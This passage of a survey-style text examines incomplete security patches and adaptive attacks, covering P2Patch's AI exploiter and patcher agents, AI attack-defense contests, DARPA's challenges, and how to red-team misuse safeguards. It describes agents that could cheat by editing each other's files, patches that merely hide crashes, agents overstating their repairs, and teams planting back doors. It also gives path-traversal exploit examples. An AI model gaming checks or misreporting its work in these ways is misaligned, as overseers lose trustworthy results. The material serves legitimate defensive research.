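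It is unclear how many of these break-ins used the bypasses. CISA added CVE-2025-53770 to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities on July 20, but in the July 22 revision of its alert, it described the original pair as under attack and the bypasses as "not actively exploited". In its August 6 analysis of the attackers' malware, *MAR-251132.c1.v1 Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities*, CISA (2025) judged that attackers had probably exploited CVE-2025-53771 too, though Microsoft had not confirmed this. Rapid7 reports that attackers switched quickly to the bypasses. Some of the 400 servers may have lacked the July 8 update, in which case the original attack would still have worked.

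### Old flaws in new attacks

Attackers had been returning to repaired flaws for years. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Stone (2022), a researcher at Project Zero, Google's team for finding such vulnerabilities, reviewed the 18 zero-days that had come to light in the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of vulnerabilities that developers had already patched, and four of those were variants of zero-days from 2021. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) lists 41 zero-days for all of 2022 and classes 17 of them as variants of previously reported flaws. Stone had put the share of variants at 25% for 2020.

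In two of the 2022 cases, one in Windows and one in the Chromium browser, the first patch blocked the route the proof of concept used but left another route to the underlying flaw. In a third, Apple's fix for an overflow in iOS checked a size against a maximum but not a minimum. An attacker rereading any of these patches could have found the weakness. Other cases had a different cause. Apple fixed a flaw in the Safari browser in 2013 but reintroduced it in 2016, and attackers were exploiting it in 2022. Keeping the old exploit as a permanent test might have caught the flaw's return, which attacking the 2013 patch when it was released could not have done.

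These counts cover only successful attacks, so they don't give the share of patches that fail. Some variants also repeat the same mistake in another part of the code rather than bypass the patch. Still, the counts show that old fixes are a good place for an attacker to look. According to Stone, a complete fix forces attackers to find a new vulnerability, study unfamiliar code and develop a new way to exploit it. An incomplete fix saves them most of that work.

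### A path check that stayed incomplete for nine years

An incomplete fix can also go unnoticed for a long time. *P2Patch* gives an example from plexus-utils, a library that many Java projects use through the build tool Maven. One of the library's functions unpacks archives, and it originally wrote each file wherever the file's name in the archive pointed. In file paths, `..` means the directory above, so an attacker could supply an archive containing a file named `../escape.txt`, and the function would write that file outside the intended directory.

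In 2016, the developers added a check. The function now refused to write a file unless its destination began with the path of the receiving directory. If that directory is `/tmp/x/target`, three files from an archive fare as follows:

| Name in the archive | Destination | 2016 check | 2025 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | `/tmp/x/target/notes.txt` | writes | writes |
| `../escape.txt` | `/tmp/x/escape.txt` | refuses | refuses |
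| `../target_EVIL/f` | `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` | writes | refuses |

The check compared characters without accounting for where a directory name ends. The path `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` begins with `/tmp/x/target` but is in a neighboring directory. In 2025, more than nine years later, the developers changed the function to reduce both paths to a standard form and require the destination to be the directory itself or to begin with `/tmp/x/target/`, including the final slash. Replaying the reported file name would not have revealed any difference between the two checks.

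The gap was narrow because an attacker could reach only neighboring paths whose names begin with the receiving directory's name. Still, someone found it independently, and it now has its own CVE number.

*P2Patch* looked for similar gaps in the official fixes for 101 vulnerabilities. For 40 of them, the researchers wrote at least one exploit that worked both before and after the fix. This offers a rough human comparison, which the 1Password study lacked, though the researchers treat the 40 only as candidate gaps. They could trace what later happened to 23. Developers had since closed 14 of those, after a median of just over two years, and 12 of the 14 repairs, or the bug reports behind them, named the same defect. The other nine were still open in August 2026, up to ten years after the original fix, and the researchers have reported all of them. An open gap is not always exploitable in practice,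 because some of the exploits directly call a library function that an outsider might have no way to reach.

### Every bypass becomes a requirement

The repair system described in *P2Patch* tries to find such gaps before anyone accepts the patch. It uses two AI agents, an exploiter and a patcher. They receive the source code, the type of weakness and the places in the code where it probably lies. They do not receive the CVE number, the official fix or any published exploit, and they have no access to the web. A run then goes through these steps:

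1. The exploiter gets three attempts to write a proof of concept, $e_0$, that works on the original program. If none works, the run ends without a patch.
2. The patcher edits the program until $e_0$ fails. It may correct its first patch twice.
3. The exploiter reads the patch and looks for another way to exploit the same vulnerability in the patched program.
4. If it succeeds, the patcher must stop the new exploit while still stopping $e_0$. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for up to four rounds.
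5. The system replays all the earlier bypasses on the result and discards the patch if any of them works again. It then runs the project's own tests, and the patcher may correct what they reveal.

In step 3, the exploiter is an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the defense. Most repair systems also try repeatedly, but they aim at the same crash or exploit throughout. Here the target grows. If $E_r$ is the set of exploits that the patch must stop after $r$ rounds, and $e_{r+1}$ is a new bypass, then

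$$E_{r+1} = E_r \cup \{e_{r+1}\}.$$

The system never removes an exploit from the set, so the patcher cannot close one route by reopening another. However, according to the published pseudocode, if the patcher changes the program again after the project's tests, the system rechecks only $e_0$ and those tests, so a late change could in principle reopen one of the other routes.

For plexus-utils, the first exploit might be `../escape.txt`, and the first patch might be the 2016 check. An exploiter who read that check could notice the missing slash and submit `../target_EVIL/f`. After that, any patch that relied on the old comparison would fail.

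### Why a failed exploit must actually run

A separate control program decides whether each agent has succeeded. It runs each exploit in a container, an isolated copy of the project's environment, and records whether the exploit reproduced the vulnerability, was blocked, or gave an inconclusive result. This check matters because an agent can argue convincingly that its patch is complete, or that its exploit works, and be wrong.

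If the patcher makes a typo in plexus-utils and the library no longer compiles, the exploit writes nothing outside the receiving directory because nothing runs. A test with only two outcomes would record the exploit as blocked. It would do the same if the run timed out or if the small test program that delivers the exploit were missing. Such runs are therefore classed as inconclusive. Counting them as blocked would reward patches for breaking the code, and counting them as successful exploits would turn every technical fault into a security finding. The exploiter can't use an inconclusive run to add a requirement, nor can the patcher use it to satisfy one.

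Each agent could also cheat by editing the other's files. The exploiter could weaken the program before attacking it, and the patcher could delete the exploits instead of fixing the code. The control program takes a snapshot of the protected files before each agent works and reverses any forbidden changes afterwards.

It is similarly careful with the project's own tests, counting a failure against a patch only if a fresh run on the original program suggests the patch caused it. This check is needed because some tests fail at random, and a project's test runner may pick up the exploit files and report them as failures.

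### Exploits for repair and exploits for scoring

Once the patcher has seen an exploit, testing the final patch against it reveals little about how complete the patch is. The researchers therefore wrote a second collection of exploits by hand, finished it before scoring, and kept it from both agents. Of these held-out exploits, 324 work on the vulnerable program and fail after the official fix, with between one and 14 for every vulnerability. The other 66 are the exploits behind the 40 candidate gaps described above, and they work both before and after the official fix. In the plexus-utils example, `../escape.txt` would belong to the first group and `../target_EVIL/f` to the second.

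The score for a patch $P$ on a collection $S$ is its coverage,

$$C(S,P) = \frac{\text{exploits in } S \text{ that } P \text{ blocks}}{\text{exploits in } S \text{ that } P \text{ blocks or that still work}}.$$

Inconclusive runs count in neither the numerator nor the denominator. The reported figures are averages over vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability counts as zero if the system produced no acceptable patch for it.

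Because the researchers sorted the exploits by whether the official fix stopped them, that fix would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. An AI-written patch that scores 0% on the second group matches the official fix there, and any higher score improves on it. The sorting also means that the two scores can't be combined to show whether the AI or the human developers wrote better patches.

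### Bypasses during construction

The benchmark covers 60 vulnerabilities in Java projects and 41 in C or C++ projects. In the main experiment, both agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The exploiter produced a working proof of concept for 99 of the 101 vulnerabilities. In 41 runs (41%), it then got past a patch that had stopped that proof of concept. It found one bypass in 26 of those runs and two to four in the other 15, for a total of 68. A system that accepted the first patch to stop the original exploit would have accepted all 41 patches.

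The control program rejects an exploit that repeats an earlier command, but no automatic check confirms that a bypass differs in substance. Some of the 68 may be the same attack in a slightly different encoding, so the researchers call 41% an upper bound on the share of runs with a substantially different bypass. A trivial re-encoding that works still shows that the patch failed, and real attackers would use it.

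The 41% applies to unfinished patches. It isn't the share of final patches that an attacker can get past, because the patcher had to close each bypass the exploiter found before the run could continue. It also isn't comparable to PatchBench's 16% for Codex, which came from a stronger model, different vulnerabilities and a fixed attack set.

The exploiter did not succeed less often in later rounds. Of the runs that reached each round, it found a bypass in 41% in the first, 37% in the second, 53% in the third and 50% in the fourth. Only 15 runs reached the third round and eight the fourth, so the later percentages are very uncertain. Programs reach a late round only if the patcher has repeatedly failed to fix them, which may explain why the rate stays high.

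### What the extra attacks added

For comparison, the researchers had the same coding agent repair each program in a single pass, with no exploit to run. They also tested a version that had the first proof of concept but no further attacks. The table gives average coverage of the held-out exploits.

| Method | Exploits the official fix stops (101 vulnerabilities) | Exploits the official fix misses (40 vulnerabilities) |
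|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| With a first proof of concept | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| With up to four rounds of further attacks | 84.7% | 62.5% |

Most of the improvement came from attacking the patched program. These attacks raised coverage for ten vulnerabilities in the first column and seven in the second, and never lowered it, so the gain from them is probably not due to chance ($p = 0.002$ and $0.016$). The gain from the first proof of concept could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.29$ and $0.50$).

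The full method scored the same as a single pass on 81 of the 101 vulnerabilities in the first column, so the difference in the averages comes from only 20 of them. It did better on 17 and worse on three. In two of those three, the full method delivered no patch. The third, a Java library called Hutool that also unpacks archives, shows that a patcher can overfit to the proof of concept it is given at the start. The single-pass patch stopped four of Hutool's five held-out exploits. In the full method, the patcher concentrated on the one route that the proof of concept demonstrated, and its patch stopped only one of the five. The exploiter found no bypass, so nothing prompted the patcher to widen the repair.

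A run of the full method cost $2.09 on average, compared with $0.45 for a single pass. Nobody tested a single pass with the larger budget. In PatchBench, spending five times as much barely improved an agent's patches, which suggests that a larger budget alone would not bring a single pass level with the full method, but PatchBench used a different agent and different tasks.

Most of the benefit came early. On the slightly smaller set of vulnerabilities that the researchers could measure at every stage, one round of attacks raised coverage of the exploits missed by the official fix from 45.7% to 55.6%, and three rounds raised it to 61.5%. A fourth round added nothing, though four of the eight runs that reached it found a new bypass. So few runs could have little effect on the average. The new bypasses may also have used routes absent from the held-out collection, in which case closing them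 would improve the program without raising its score.

### Other models and other repair systems

The researchers repeated the full procedure with three more models, using the same model for both agents each time.

| Model | Accepted patches (of 101) | Runs with a bypass | Exploits the official fix stops | Exploits the official fix misses | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 100 | 47% | 92.1% | 79.5% | $2.43 |
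| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 41% | 84.7% | 62.5% | $2.09 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94 | 35% | 82.1% | 60.8% | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 66 | 31% | 59.4% | 40.0% | $0.16 |

GLM 5.2 had the most bypasses during construction and the best final patches, so a high bypass rate here doesn't imply poor final patches. Perhaps a better exploiter finds more flaws for the patcher to fix. But a poor patcher could also produce a high rate, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations because each model did both the attacking and the patching.

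People still had to read the patches because the automatic checks missed some bad ones. Two reviewers examined every patch that had passed those checks, without knowing which model or method had produced it. They looked for unwanted changes in function, weakened security code, altered build files, disabled tests and new risks. They rejected one patch by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26 by GPT-5.6-luna, although all 27 had stopped every exploit in their run and passed the project's tests. The GPT-5.6-luna patches that the reviewers accepted stopped an average of 90.9% of the exploits that the official fix stops. The model's low score in the table comes mainly from the 35 vulnerabilities it left without an acceptable patch.

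Held-out exploits can also be used to score patches from systems that work in other ways. LoopRepair, a recent system that checks patches against a single crashing input, reported patches for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities. Only ten of those patches stopped every held-out exploit that the official fix stops. PatchAgent, one of the systems that had failed many of PVBench's developer-written tests, did much better, with 83.6% coverage on the 16 vulnerabilities it shared with this benchmark, compared with 92.9% for the new system. All the systems ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, but they started from different information about the vulnerability, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attacking the patch. The new system's developers also wrote the exploits and ran the comparison.

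### What a failed search leaves open

The method resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, in which one program proposes a solution, another searches for a case where it fails, and each failure becomes a new constraint. In the classical form, the second program can check every possible case, so if it finds no failure, the solution is correct. An AI agent with a limited number of attempts can't guarantee that. In the published pseudocode, the search ends the first time the exploiter proposes nothing or proposes an exploit that doesn't work. Four runs instead ended after the exploiter found a new bypass in the last permitted round, so it never attacked the patches that closed those four bypasses.

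The held-out exploits show that a patch can still be vulnerable after a search for bypasses fails. Of the 98 accepted patches by Claude Haiku 4.5, 22 left open at least one attack that the official fix stops. For at least six of those 22, the exploiter had looked for a bypass and found none. These included the patches for Hutool and for DependencyCheck, a tool that scans software for vulnerable components. The final DependencyCheck patch stopped only two of six held-out exploits. A person had come up with the other four, but the agent did not find any of them in the time it had.

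The 84.7% figure has a weaker form of the same limitation. The held-out exploits are better evidence than the ones the patcher had seen, because they are independent of the repair. But they are a fixed set, limited to the routes their writers thought of, and a new attacker who read each finished patch might find others. The researchers have also published most of the collection, so future models may learn from it and developers could tune their systems against it. They withheld 46 of the 390 exploits because those exploits, or others that share their test code, work against gaps that may still be open.

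## What changes when attackers and defenders take turns?

In *P2Patch*, one agent attacks another agent's draft patches to improve them. In a contest, the attacker instead wants the defense to fail, and play continues after a successful attack. The attacker can examine the patched program before choosing the next exploit, and the defender can study an exploit that worked and change the program again. The software also carries over between rounds, so a feature that a patch breaks stays broken in later rounds unless someone repairs it. Few contests allow all of this, and their rules also determine what counts as winning.

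### Repeated rounds on unpublished vulnerabilities

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents against each other under all these conditions. They used five software environments whose flaws had no public advisory or fix at the time, so agents couldn't look up a published fix, which some models seem to have done in the 1Password study. Four of the environments contain flaws the researchers had investigated, including some they had reported privately, and the fifth is a protocol variant they built themselves. The paper identifies the environments only as A, B, C, D0 and D1 to protect the affected software.

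The experiment had 576 rounds in 84 contests, or about seven per contest. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and continued the same sessions from round to round. The attacker saw the latest patch and, where available, the exploit that had started the contest. The defender saw the attacker's exploits. An automatic evaluator checked whether the program built, was secure and still performed its legitimate functions. The defender won only if the repair passed all three checks.

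The main analysis covers the 117 rounds in which the defender moved first and changed the source code. The attacker won 115 of them. Both of the defender's wins came in environment A, where 49 of the rounds took place.

In a second analysis, Heldt and colleagues counted test intervals, which are periods when someone tested the software without changing it. They took the intervals from the defender's activity and kept those in which the original exploit failed and someone had also tried at least one other exploit. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of these 524 intervals (18%).

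### Why 115 wins are not 115 bypasses

The 98% and the 18% count different events, so they can diverge. Suppose a contest uses the image program described earlier, the original exploit is a file with a width of zero, and the attacker also has a file with a height of zero.

| Round | What the defender does | What happens | Winner | Intervals | Intervals in which another exploit works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
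| 1 | Makes the program refuse every file | Both exploits fail, but valid files no longer open | Attacker | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Replaces this with a width check, then adds a height check | The zero-height file works after the first edit. After the second, both exploits fail, but so do some valid files | Attacker | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Corrects the height check | Both exploits fail and valid files open. The attacker reads the patch and finds that very large dimensions still cause an overflow | Attacker | 1 | 0 |

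The attacker wins all three rounds, and another exploit works in one of the four intervals. The defender loses the first two rounds by damaging the program. The attacker gets past a submitted patch only in the third round.

Nobody knows how many of the 115 real wins resemble the third round, because Heldt and colleagues reviewed the status of the patch in detail for only five rounds. They warn against reading every win as a bypass. In one reviewed round, a test confirmed that the defender's change had stopped the original exploit. The attacker then read the patch, and an attack succeeded in a later test.

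Other results in the paper suggest that the defender often failed without much help from the attacker. In a separate experiment, seven combinations of model and agent software tried to repair the same five environments with no opponent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average repair score was 0 in environments C and D0 and 0.08 in D1. Those three environments account for 47 of the attacker's 115 wins. A patch can score zero despite partial success, as one did when it stopped the initial exploit but failed other security tests. The agents also often overrated their repairs. In nine of the twelve cases where an agent claimed to have completely repaired one of these unpublished flaws, it scored below 1.

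The rounds also depend on one another, because they share sessions and code. A defender who misunderstands the flaw in the first round may lose the next six for the same reason, so the 117 rounds are much weaker evidence than 117 independent contests.

The 18% figure has different weaknesses. Some intervals capture half-finished work that the defender would never have submitted, which pushes the figure up. The figure also covers only the exploits that someone tried, which pushes it down. Defenders who test more often also contribute more intervals. The 18% is close to PatchBench's 16% for Codex, but PatchBench counted one finished patch per vulnerability.

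Defenders looked far better in a more conventional test in the same paper. The test used 209 published memory-safety vulnerabilities, and a repair passed if the patched software built and the known exploit no longer had visible effects. The three systems tested produced passing repairs for between 57% and 85% of the vulnerabilities. The two tests used different software and mostly different models, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of taking turns. The researchers also report no comparable rounds in which the attacker couldn't see the patch, so their results don't measure how much an attacker gains from reading it.

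### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Machines had competed under similar rules ten years earlier. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. Seven automated systems competed for nearly $4 million in prizes, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, had finished first. Each system ran its own copies of the same network services, with planted vulnerabilities. The systems tried to exploit their rivals' copies while replacing their own with patched versions. The final lasted 96 rounds and used 82 services.

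In *House Rules*, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) explain how they and the other organizers designed the scoring. Each system could download the patched programs its rivals had submitted in the previous round, along with any network traffic filters. The programs were compiled and came without source code. The organizers delayed each replacement by one round to allow for this inspection. The service scored nothing in that round, which was meant to imitate the loss from taking a real service offline.

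In every other round, each service earned

$$\text{score} = \text{availability} \times \text{security} \times \text{evaluation}.$$

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two scores, one for how many functional tests the program passed and one for how much extra time, memory and storage it used. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the service in that round and 1 otherwise. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of the six rivals that the team exploited. The organizers multiplied the terms, so a program that refused all traffic scored zero however secure it was.

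Because of the delay, patching could gain or lose points for a team. Suppose that a patch works perfectly, that the team exploits none of its rivals, and that $k$ rounds remain, including the one lost to the replacement. If rivals exploit the old program in every round, leaving it alone earns $k$ points and patching it earns $2(k-1)$, so patching earns more when $k$ is greater than 2. If nobody can exploit the old program, leaving it alone earns $2k$ points and patching still earns $2(k-1)$, which is two fewer. Rivals proved only 20 of the 82 services vulnerable. Price and colleagues conclude that a team would have done better to patch only after a successful attack. One team replaced all but three of its services, apparently whether or not anyone had attacked them.

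A program with a known flaw could therefore earn the full security score just because six rivals had failed to exploit it. The same program would have scored zero in the qualifying event, where the organizers ran exploits written by the programs' authors and a replacement had to stop at least one. The organizers dropped these exploits from the final because they expected teams to keep changing their programs, which would probably stop prepared exploits from working. In hindsight, Price and colleagues think keeping the exploits might have given the teams more reason to defend.

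The teams did use their access to one another's patches, though partly for deception. One team put an easily found buffer overflow into most of its replacement programs. Rivals could trigger it in common analysis tools, but a difference in the contest hardware made it unreachable during play, and several teams wasted attacks on it. Several teams also hid back doors in their patched programs in case a rival copied them, but no rival did. An attacker with full access to a patch can still lack the skill to exploit it. Price and colleagues found no case in which a team exploited a flaw that a rival's patch had introduced by accident.

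Some teams also worked around the availability score. The organizers penalized extra memory and processor time because they wanted targeted repairs instead of general hardening. Many of the programs were tiny, so the organizers had padded them with an unneeded document and a calculation over its contents. Teams removed the padding and used the freed memory and processor time for general hardening. Another team made its successful exploits end in an infinite loop, which could slow down the victim's other services. Price and colleagues did not check whether this changed anyone's score.

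### Pooled proofs of concept in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and dropped direct attacks between teams. Automated systems, most built around language models, had to find and repair vulnerabilities in real open-source projects written in C and Java. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, when their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help.

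In the semifinal, the organizers tested each patch against a single proof of concept. The scoring guide for the final (AIxCC, 2025) set a harder test. The organizers gathered every valid proof of concept for a vulnerability from all seven teams, added those written by the challenge's creators, and, after the deadline, ran the whole collection on each patched program. A patch earned points only if it stopped all of them and the program still passed its functional tests. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the fourth-placed team's account, points out that it was no longer enough for a patch to stop the inputs a team had found itself.

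The final was a better test than replaying one exploit, because rivals with different methods had produced the inputs. But the rivals hadn't seen the patch when they wrote the inputs, so these were still a fixed attack set.

The number of tests also varied from one vulnerability to the next. In an example from the AIxCC guide, three teams and the challenge authors supplied five proofs of concept for one vulnerability, while a single team supplied the only one for another. That team is tested only against its own input. A team that is good at finding vulnerabilities could therefore face weaker tests on the flaws its rivals missed.

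The rules gave teams little reason to enlarge the pool of proofs of concept. Further proofs of concept for the same vulnerability earned no extra points. If a team submitted several, only the last one counted, and its value fell over time to half the original. Submitting an extra variant could therefore lower a team's score, though the variant might have exposed a rival's weak patch. All seven teams filtered out duplicates before submitting, so their systems may have found variants that the organizers never received.

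*PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organizers also reviewed patches by hand after the competition. They forbade repairs that merely hid a problem, such as removing every call that frees memory so that none is freed twice. No collection of crashing inputs would catch such a patch, because the patch does stop the crash.

### Patches that only a reviewer rejected

In a later study, *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how often bad patches get past automatic checks. They ran two repair agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, on the 63 vulnerabilities that the organizers had placed in the final. MultiRetrieval is a simple agent from the winning team's system. Both agents received working proofs of concept and crash reports, and could make several attempts. Two experts then examined the patches that had passed the usual automatic checks.

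| Agent | Passed the automatic checks | Rejected by the experts | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 | 37.7% |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 | 45.6% |

The paper describes these as counts of patches, but they seem to be counts of vulnerabilities, because subtracting the rejected cases leaves 33 and 31, the numbers of vulnerabilities that the two agents could repair. These are laboratory runs, and none of the patches came from a competing team. The researchers chose models from around the time of the contest to avoid memorized answers, so newer models would probably do better.

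Only some of the patches the experts rejected left a vulnerability open. For an infinite loop, the agents often added a fixed limit on repetitions without correcting the cause. One patch for a library that unpacks archives converted relative links to absolute ones, when it should only have checked where they led. Another stopped a crash by deleting a call that freed memory, which created a memory leak.

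Zhang and colleagues also report how accurate the finalists' own patches were. Team Atlanta, the winner, reached 83.8%, and Trail of Bits, in second place, reached 79.2%. These were the most accurate of the high-scoring systems, but 16% to 21% of their patches were incorrect. Shellphish reached 100%, probably in part because it filtered its patches strictly and fuzzed each patched program for five minutes. Two other teams reached only 32% and 23%, largely because they submitted bursts of invalid patches for one or two challenges. The contest's own accuracy measure counted duplicates as errors, so low accuracy may partly reflect repetition.

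*ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's own account, reports results by vulnerability. The system's patches passed the team's tests for 42 vulnerabilities. After manual inspection, the organizers awarded points for 31 of these and none for the other 11, or 26%.

Some systems did repair more flaws than they had been shown. The organizers had put five overflows in shadowsocks, a networking tool, that repeated the same mistake in one large function. Three teams patched some of these without a proof of concept, because their systems recognized the pattern and corrected every instance.

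### Fifteen-minute matches between AI agents

In an attack-and-defense contest, two teams receive identical vulnerable machines. Each team tries to break into the other's machine while keeping its own secure and running. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 such matches between teams of AI agents on the training platform Hack The Box. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, both running on Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had full control of its team's machine. The attacker started with only the rival machine's network address, so it could probe a patched service but could not read the patch.

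With two teams per match, the study has 46 results for each role:

| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker gained access to the rival's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defender patched at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% |
| The defender patched and kept its services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| The defender did both, and the rival never got in | 7 | 15.2% |

When a single patch counted as success, defenders did better than attackers, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.02$). The advantage disappeared when success also required defenders to keep their services running. Defending agents often interrupted services by changing settings unrelated to the vulnerability, such as those for remote login.

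These results are weak evidence against the claim that AI favors attackers, though Balassone and colleagues present them as a challenge to it. With 46 results, the difference between the attackers' rate and the defenders' strictest rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 4 points in the defenders' favor to 30 in the attackers'. An attacker can also succeed even when the defender patches a vulnerability, by getting in through a second flaw or before the patch is in place. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. Two of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software that the paper recommends to defenders.

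The attackers were also too weak to test the defenses properly. Twelve of the 23 matches ended in a draw, and in the most common outcome neither team captured anything and both kept their services running. In these 15-minute matches, a defender whose rival never found a way in got credit for keeping it out, even if its patch had made no difference. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes 20-minute matches across ten machines, including one between GPT-5 and a model called alias1, and also reports a striking lack of successful attacks.

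## How should a defense be scored against an adaptive attacker?

Some of the patches in the 15-minute matches may have held only because the attackers couldn't break into anything. A defense's score always depends partly on who attacked it, so a good test measures the attacker too. Two published guides help with this. A 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues lists common mistakes in testing image classifiers. Guidance published in 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute addresses misuse safeguards, the measures that keep people from getting dangerous help from an AI model. Neither covers software patches, but most of their advice applies there too.

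### Before the attack

The tester starts by writing down the threat model. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* turns a rule for users, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such attacks. Describing the attackers also helps. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a "novice" with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. For the image program described earlier, the threat model could be that the attacker chooses every byte of the file and wins if the program reads or writes outside the memory it reserved. Without a written threat model, two testers could attack the same patch and disagree about whether they had broken it.

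Next, the developer saves an exact copy of the defense, including its settings, and doesn't change it until the test is over. If the developer fixes weaknesses during the test, the attacker's successes are spread across several versions, and no version has been through the whole test. Heldt and colleagues couldn't say how many of the attacker's 115 wins were bypasses, partly because they had not recorded the exact version of the code tested in every round.

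Some defenses change while in use. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that collects new jailbreaks and retrains its model and filters on them every 24 hours. Testing a frozen copy can't show how quickly such a system recovers, so they suggest measuring that separately. The frozen copy must also be no stronger than the version users get. Scores also go out of date because people keep inventing jailbreaks after release, so the AI Security Institute asks developers to plan regular retests.

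The attackers then receive the design, preferably as source code. Besides Kerckhoffs's argument, a practical reason for this is that a test may last a few weeks, while real attackers can keep trying for years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes compensating for this by giving the red team, the people who attack a system on its developer's behalf, an extra advantage. The developer could give them full knowledge of the defense or loosen its thresholds to make it easier to attack. Full knowledge seems the better choice because it leaves the defense unchanged. If attackers fail against a looser filter, the real one should resist them too, but if they succeed, the tester has learned little about the real one.

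Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors included uninformed attackers only to show that some detectors failed even against them. According to Carlini and colleagues, the two now regret not making this clear, and they ask others not to cite the study to support testing against uninformed attackers.

The people who built a defense should not be the only ones who attack it. If they overlooked image height when they wrote a patch, they will probably overlook it again when they attack the patch. A separate internal team or an outside company is less likely to overlook the same thing.

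### During the attack

An adaptive attacker needs to see the result of each attempt. Someone attacking a patch needs the program's output and the sanitizer's reports, and someone attacking a chatbot needs its replies. Testers can provide more feedback than a real attacker would get, as Nasr and colleagues did with the filters' confidence scores, but they should report doing so because an attacker who learns only whether a message got through may do much worse.

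The tester also states the budget in queries, hours, money and people, along with any AI model the attackers used. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of attack steps to check whether the budget is large enough. If more attacks succeed, the first budget was too small. With the usual limit on pixel changes, white-box attacks on image classifiers generally stop improving within 100 to 1,000 steps. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Attacks that use only the model's outputs may need over 100,000 queries.

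With language models, the attacker's success rate may not level off within any practical budget. In the contests run by Jain and colleagues, it was still rising after 15 rounds. If the rate doesn't level off, the tester can report a result only for the budget used.

Some safeguards would interrupt the test. If a service bans suspicious accounts, the red team will spend much of its time opening new ones. Clymer and colleagues therefore let the red team continue, tell its members when they would have been banned, and add a time penalty for each ban. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If this takes five hours, and a red teamer gets a dangerous answer after ten hours of work and two bans, the testers record 20 hours. This is an approximation, since people may get faster at opening accounts with practice.

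Attackers should show that they can succeed before anyone treats their failures as evidence that a defense works. Carlini and colleagues advise running any new attack on defenses that others have already broken, or on models made weak on purpose. Testers can also switch off parts of the defense. If a model's protection supposedly comes from random choices, an attack should succeed once those choices are fixed. If it still fails, the attack probably has a bug. For patches, the zero-width check would be a good trial, because an attacker who reads that patch and never tries a height of zero will probably miss subtler gaps too.

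### Counting the results

An attack counts as a success only after someone has run it and observed the forbidden effect, as in *P2Patch*. But the checks can be wrong. Heldt and colleagues replayed 41 checks from one task on different versions of the software. Three security checks correctly failed on the vulnerable program and passed on a repaired one. Seven checks passed on a version that didn't work at all, presumably because a program that does nothing can't do harm, but a separate check rejected that version.

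The tester also has to check that legitimate uses still work. Carlini and colleagues ask for a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images and, if the defense rejects suspicious inputs, a curve showing how many ordinary inputs it rejects at each threshold. They add that even a small loss of ordinary accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are rare and do little damage. Organizations can reasonably weigh this tradeoff differently, so a test report should give separate results for security and function, although contests have to combine them to pick a winner.

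A defense's final score should come from attacks that its developer did not use while building it. Carlini and colleagues warn against scoring with even the strongest known attack if the developer trained against it, because the defense has adjusted to that attack. *P2Patch* reserved a set of exploits for scoring. When the final test is an AI agent rather than a list of exploits, the developer should have practiced against a different agent. Once the developer has seen the results and changed the defense, the next version needs a new final test.

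In one experiment, Heldt and colleagues planned 50 runs but excluded five, two because of errors in the test software and three because they had no score. They left these runs out instead of scoring them as zero, but kept runs in which the agent ran out of time. The same rule works for attackers. Running out of budget counts as a failure, but a run on a broken test machine is excluded because it provides no evidence about the patch.

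Suppose an attacker makes one run against each of 100 patches, with 10 bypasses, 80 failures and 10 inconclusive runs. The bypass rate among the conclusive runs is 10 out of 90, or 11%, but if every run had been conclusive, the rate could have been anywhere from 10% to 20%. Publishing all three counts lets readers see this range. The range matters most if the inconclusive runs differ from the rest, for example because attacks that nearly work tend to crash the test machine.

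### Scores that depend on the budget

Many evaluations report the share of attempts that succeed. A low share can be misleading because attackers rarely stop after one attempt. By the earlier formula for independent attempts, a 2% chance per attempt becomes, over 50 attempts,

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64,$$

or about 64%.

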